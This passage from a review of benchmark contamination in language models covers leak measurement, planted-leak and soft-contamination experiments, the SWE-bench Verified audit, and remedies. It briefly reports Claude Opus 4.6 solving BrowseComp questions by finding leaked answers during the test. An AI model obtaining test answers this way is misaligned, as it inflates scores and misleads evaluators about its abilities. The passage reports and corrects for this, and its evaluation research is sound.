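SQuAD's contamination rate ranges from 1.5% to 40.1% across corpora, although the test and the matching rule stay the same. Xu and colleagues think DCLM-baseline has higher rates than a single crawl because it is larger and draws on the better pages from a decade of crawls. GSM8K's rate rose from 0.7% to 74.2% in a month, then fell to 7.3%. MGSM, a multilingual benchmark built from GSM8K problems, rose to 72.8% in the same crawl where GSM8K reached 74.2%. One website with a copy of the test set could cause a jump like that. So it makes little sense to give a benchmark's contamination rate without naming the corpus, and a developer who trains on several crawls will collect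 more leaks than any one crawl contains.

The SQuAD figure also doesn't establish that the test questions leaked. The monitor searches for the question itself in GSM8K, but for reading-comprehension tests it searches for the passage, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. A SQuAD match shows raw text contamination, but the questions may be absent.

The monitor applies one rule to every benchmark, so its figures are much easier to compare than the entries in the CONDA database. But it covers only text that outsiders can download. It can't show whether a developer removed the test items before training, and it provides no data on closed models, for which the database collects indirect evidence.

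### Altered copies in training

Neither registry measures what a leak does to a score. Two of the workshop papers did, in different ways.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. This definition is narrower than the 2023 paper's because it leaves out annotation guidelines and raw text without answers. They then asked whether altered copies of test items help a model as much as exact copies.

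They divided each dataset into equal training, test and spare parts. They further pre-trained GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on exact or altered test items mixed with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Then they fine-tuned it on the training part and tested it. For comparison, they did the same with items from the spare part, which are not in the test. This comparison was needed to tell whether a model had gained from seeing the test or only from more practice at the task.

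The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on SQuAD and the Children's Book Test, in which the model fills in a word missing from a story. A model with no further pre-training scored 41.76% on SQuAD and 19.41% on the Children's Book Test.

| Text in the further pre-training | SQuAD, test items | SQuAD, spare items | Book Test, test items | Book Test, spare items |
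|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 53.38 | 52.44 | 52.06 | 44.19 |
| Answers replaced by GPT-3.5's | 52.72 | 50.63 | 49.59 | 49.02 |
| Passage removed | 38.77 | 44.62 | 46.51 | 40.77 |

Exact copies of the SQuAD test items raised the score by 11.6 points, while exact copies of the spare items raised it by 10.7. The leak therefore added about one point, roughly the standard deviation between runs. On the Children's Book Test, it added nearly eight. On three summarisation datasets, the differences between test and spare items were mostly within the noise. Leaked SQuAD items with the passage removed lowered the score below that of the model that had never seen them, perhaps because their format was so unlike the test's.

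Palavalli and colleagues are most concerned about the second row, where altered test items led to a SQuAD score two points higher than altered spare items did. They argue that existing filters generally can't detect such copies. That is doubtful here, because only the answers changed, so a search for the question or the passage would have found every item. The alteration was also slight, since GPT-3.5's answers matched the originals about three quarters of the time. The experiment shows that leaked test items still raise scores when their answers are changed slightly, but it provides little evidence about reworded questions or about large models, which memorise more.

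### New twins of an old benchmark

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a new test that closely resembled an old, public one and compared models' scores on the two. This method also works on closed models. If a model does better on the public test, the difference is an estimate of its score inflation. General practice at the task should raise both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

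The comparison depends on the two versions being equally hard. Haimes and colleagues wrote a new version of part of the misconceptions section of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They left out the questions that were selected because an early GPT-3 got them wrong, since that model was no longer available to repeat the selection. They wrote each new question by hand, modeling it on a randomly drawn original, and did not use language models in the writing.

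The new set then had to pass four checks:

- Three models whose training predated TruthfulQA had to do about equally well on both sets. The gaps were between 1.2 and 3.3 points.
- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- People who saw two old questions and a new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.
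- A measure of similarity in meaning had to show no significant difference between the sets.

Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models on both versions and found scores inflated by up to 16 points. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the open model Mistral 7B. An earlier study had measured how often the same three models could fill in a hidden wrong answer from TruthfulQA word for word. GPT-3.5 did so 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 7B 15%. This order is the reverse of the order for inflation, so the results don't support the idea that models that recite more also gain more, though three models are too few to establish anything.

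The result is less conclusive than Haimes and colleagues claim. Passing the checks doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty, because for two of the three older models the margin of error on the difficulty gap was seven or eight points. Those models were also much weaker than GPT-4, so their scores might not show whether the new questions were harder in ways that matter to a stronger model. A gap of 16 points is hard to explain this way, but one of 8.5 is less secure. Besides contamination, the method also captures every other benefit of a test being public, including a developer's choice of whichever training settings score best on it.

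The checks are still stricter than usual. When Haimes and colleagues applied them to GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K by another group, they could tell the two sets apart. Parts of their own twin dataset appeared on the web from 1 January 2024, so they vouch for it only with models whose training data ends before that date, which excludes all current models.

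## How much leaks inflate scores and what scores can still show

### Why leaked and clean items are hard to compare

The simplest way to estimate score inflation is to compare a model's results on the leaked items with its results on the rest. In an invented example, a quarter of a benchmark's items have leaked, and a model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the others. Its overall score is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60 = 67.5%. That is 7.5 points above its score on the clean items, and the leak appears to account for the difference.

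That figure is correct only if the model would also have scored 60% on the leaked items without the leak. If those items are easier and it would have got 80% of them right anyway, its score without the leak would have been 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65%, so the leak added only 2.5 points. If they are harder and it would have got 40% of them right, the leak added 12.5 points.

At the CONDA workshop, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues raised the problem of differences between test items, and later evidence suggests the problem is real. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for equivalents of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They were more likely to find equivalents of easier problems.

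Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, including Dieuwke Hupkes, used this kind of comparison in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024). They define a model's "estimated performance gain" as its score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean items. Their method, ConTAM, tracks how this gain changes as the rule for flagging an item as contaminated becomes stricter. They applied it to 13 benchmarks and seven models from two older families, Llama 1 and Pythia.

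Leaks raised the largest Llama model's score by an estimated 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. The Pythia models gained much less, roughly 2 to 8 points. On two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, text matching flagged up to about half the items as leaked, but no model gained measurably. The share of leaked items is therefore a poor guide to how much scores are inflated. Larger models generally gained more from a leak where they still had room to improve.

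Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this type of analysis shows only a correlation. They may also have overestimated the gains, because they chose the matching rule and cut-off that produced the statistically clearest gain for each benchmark. That selection would favor a rule that happened to flag easy items.

### Planting leaks on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by choosing which items to leak. For *LeakScale* (2026), Divyansh Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task offers four values for completing a program, and a private list determines which is correct. Nobody can work out the answer from the task, so a model that has not seen the list should score about 25%.

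For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Singh trained one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has one result with the leak and one without it, at the same difficulty.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the gains in points. Singh also tested a reworded version of each task and a version with renamed data fields.

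| Model and language | Without leak | With leak | Gain | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The leak raised the score in every case. Yet even after training on each answer 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, the adapters solved at most 36% of the tasks. Model size had no consistent effect, since the larger Gemma gained more on SQL and the smaller Mistral more on Python. Singh also chose the adapter's strength separately for each row, which makes the gains hard to compare across models.

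The experiment shows that a leak can raise a score and that the gain can persist after rewording. Subtracting these gains from real benchmark scores would be a mistake, because the experiment uses arbitrary answers and so measures only recall. A model that can already solve an ordinary test item gains nothing from having seen it.

*LeakScale* kept the number of repetitions fixed. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) varied it by pre-training small models from scratch on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test split. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more.

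The split contains about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies made up 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model, which has 344 million parameters. An accidental leak is very unlikely to make up that much of a modern corpus of trillions of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

Even the most contaminated of the small MATH models tested on reworded problems or changed numbers scored practically zero, like the clean models. The leaks differed from those in *LeakScale*, which explains the apparent conflict between the results. *LeakScale*'s reworded tasks keep the identifying key that the adapter had learned to link with the answer. The small MATH models had memorised whole solutions and lacked the mathematical ability to adapt them.

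Randomness also easily disrupted their recitation. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models only by about half. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and longer solutions leave more room for such errors.

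A single copy of the test split made its solutions much more predictable to most of the models, but hardly changed their scores. A model can therefore show detectable traces of a leak without scoring much higher, contrary to the speculation by Sainz and colleagues that the two go together.

### Training on equivalent problems

Spiesberger and colleagues studied soft contamination, in which a model trains on close equivalents of the test items. They count a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. To find such examples, they converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data into numerical representations of meaning, then used a language model to judge the closest matches.

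They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The best standard filter caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had missed these copies and have since removed them.

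Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the half it had seen in rewritten form and on the other half. Accuracy on a control test with detective puzzles stayed flat. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the model improved at one benchmark's type of question but not at a related task. The control is weak evidence, since Olmo scored close to chance on it throughout.

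The results varied by benchmark. On ZebraLogic, equivalents barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, they raised accuracy on unseen items by 7.2 points and HumanEval accuracy from 55.3% to 67%. These gains look more like learning to program than contamination.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data with what they consider a realistic share of equivalents, four for each leaked item in 10,000 training examples. On unseen MuSR items, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the equivalents. But that share comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many natural equivalents, while the search found none for MuSR. The result therefore shows how much scores could rise on a benchmark with many equivalents online, but it doesn't measure how much MuSR scores have been inflated.

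This type of inflation is also hard to detect with the method of Haimes and colleagues, who write a new twin of a benchmark. If training on equivalent items improves a model's results on unseen items of the same type, its score on the twin will rise too.

### SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well models repair software. Its 500 tasks come from public bug reports in 12 Python projects, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create.

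One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that were not in it. If no model could solve the faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

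The other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models over up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official repair exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another repair word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third when the prompt identified the task only by its number.

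These examples show that models from three companies were trained on at least some of the material. But OpenAI published no leakage rate, so it is unknown how much of the 80.9% came from memorization. Its statement that improvements on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure is plausible, but the audit measured the faults in the tests much better than the effect of the leaks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark in the same way, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete repair. The result covers only models tested by February 2026, and later ones may have trained on the benchmark's public part.

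A model with web access can also find answers during the test. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find online, and copies of the answers have appeared on the web. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a BrowseComp score after an improved check flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have overstated the inflation almost fourfold, the same mistake as in the invented example.

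### High scores that leaks do not explain

If leaks were the main reason for high scores, benchmarks with hidden test items should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign of this in a study of 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models, and they measure this with an index between 0 and 1:

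S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

A small gap between the top five models gives an index close to 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or above), and saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks.

The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The index also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. When they used the actual number, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of the five. The study gives no reason to think that hiding a test keeps it useful for longer, but a substantial benefit is still possible.

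Solutions to open problems are much better evidence that AI systems can do more than recall. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof checker Lean has verified the disproof. No training corpus could have contained it, because nobody had found a disproof before.

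Such results show what a system can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds, which is what a benchmark score is supposed to measure. A model could help settle a famous conjecture and still have an inflated score on a leaked test. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against taking their own findings as proof that progress is an illusion.

### What each remedy prevents and costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
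|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Training on the items themselves | Training on their sources or on similar problems; answers found during the test | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Fresh questions | Training on the items, if they are newer than the model | Familiar types of question; answers found during the test | Constant work; scores are hard to compare over time |
| Rewritten items | Some recall of exact wording | Recall of the content | Rewriting can change the difficulty |
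| Open training data | Nothing directly, but outsiders can search for leaks | Equivalents that a search misses | Developers must reveal their data |

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that hiding a test blocks only one of five ways answers can reach a model. The model may still have trained on the documents behind the questions, on later reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on many problems of the same pattern. It may also find the answers during the test. Their example is a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. Prior exposure to those reports would spoil the benchmark as a test of reasoning, but reading the medical literature is a legitimate way to prepare for a test of medical knowledge.

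Rewriting existing items takes less work than writing new ones, but it can leave much of the inflation in place. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, trained a small Llama model on half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It scored 60.6% on that half, against 43.4% for a version trained on the other half, so the leak had added 17.2 points. Paraphrasing the questions and answer options left 14.7 points of inflation. Shuffling the options as well reduced it to 8.4, which suggests that the model had partly memorised the position of the right answer.

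*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, in which benchmark makers would publish the internal numerical state that a model computes from each question instead of the question's text. Other models could answer from a translated version of that state, but developers could not use it for ordinary training. The idea depends on translating these states accurately between very different models.

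Of the four remedies in the table, only open training data lets outsiders measure contamination directly. It also exposes developers to criticism that more secretive competitors avoid. Spiesberger and colleagues found the ZebraLogic copies only because Olmo's data was public, and they caution that Olmo may be no more contaminated than other models.

### Which conclusions suffer most

Leaks most weaken claims about absolute performance, because any inflation directly raises the reported score. A claim that a model solves 80% of a certain type of problem needs evidence that the model had not seen the test items, and that evidence is rarely available for closed models.

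Leaks are less likely to change a ranking when the gaps between scores are large. Even a leak that all models share can change a ranking, because it can raise some scores more than others. In *LeakScale*, the same planted leak added 3.2 points for one model and 10.7 for another on the same SQL tasks. The best models' scores often differ by much less than that. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed the top three models between 94.7% and 95.45% in September 2026. Even without any leaks, a gap of 0.75 points would be too small to rank them on a test of 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

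Score trends over time are also biased, because an older benchmark has had longer to spread across the web. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could be due to better programming, greater exposure to the test data, or both. A series of fresh tests avoids this bias only if each edition is equally difficult.

A leaked test of a dangerous capability makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. Leaks are more worrying in tests of safe behaviour, because a model that has memorised the approved answers may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Low scores on a leaked capability test are still useful, because a model that fails even with the answers in its training data probably lacks the ability. This inference requires sound test items, and many of the SWE-bench tasks that o3 failed were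 flawed.
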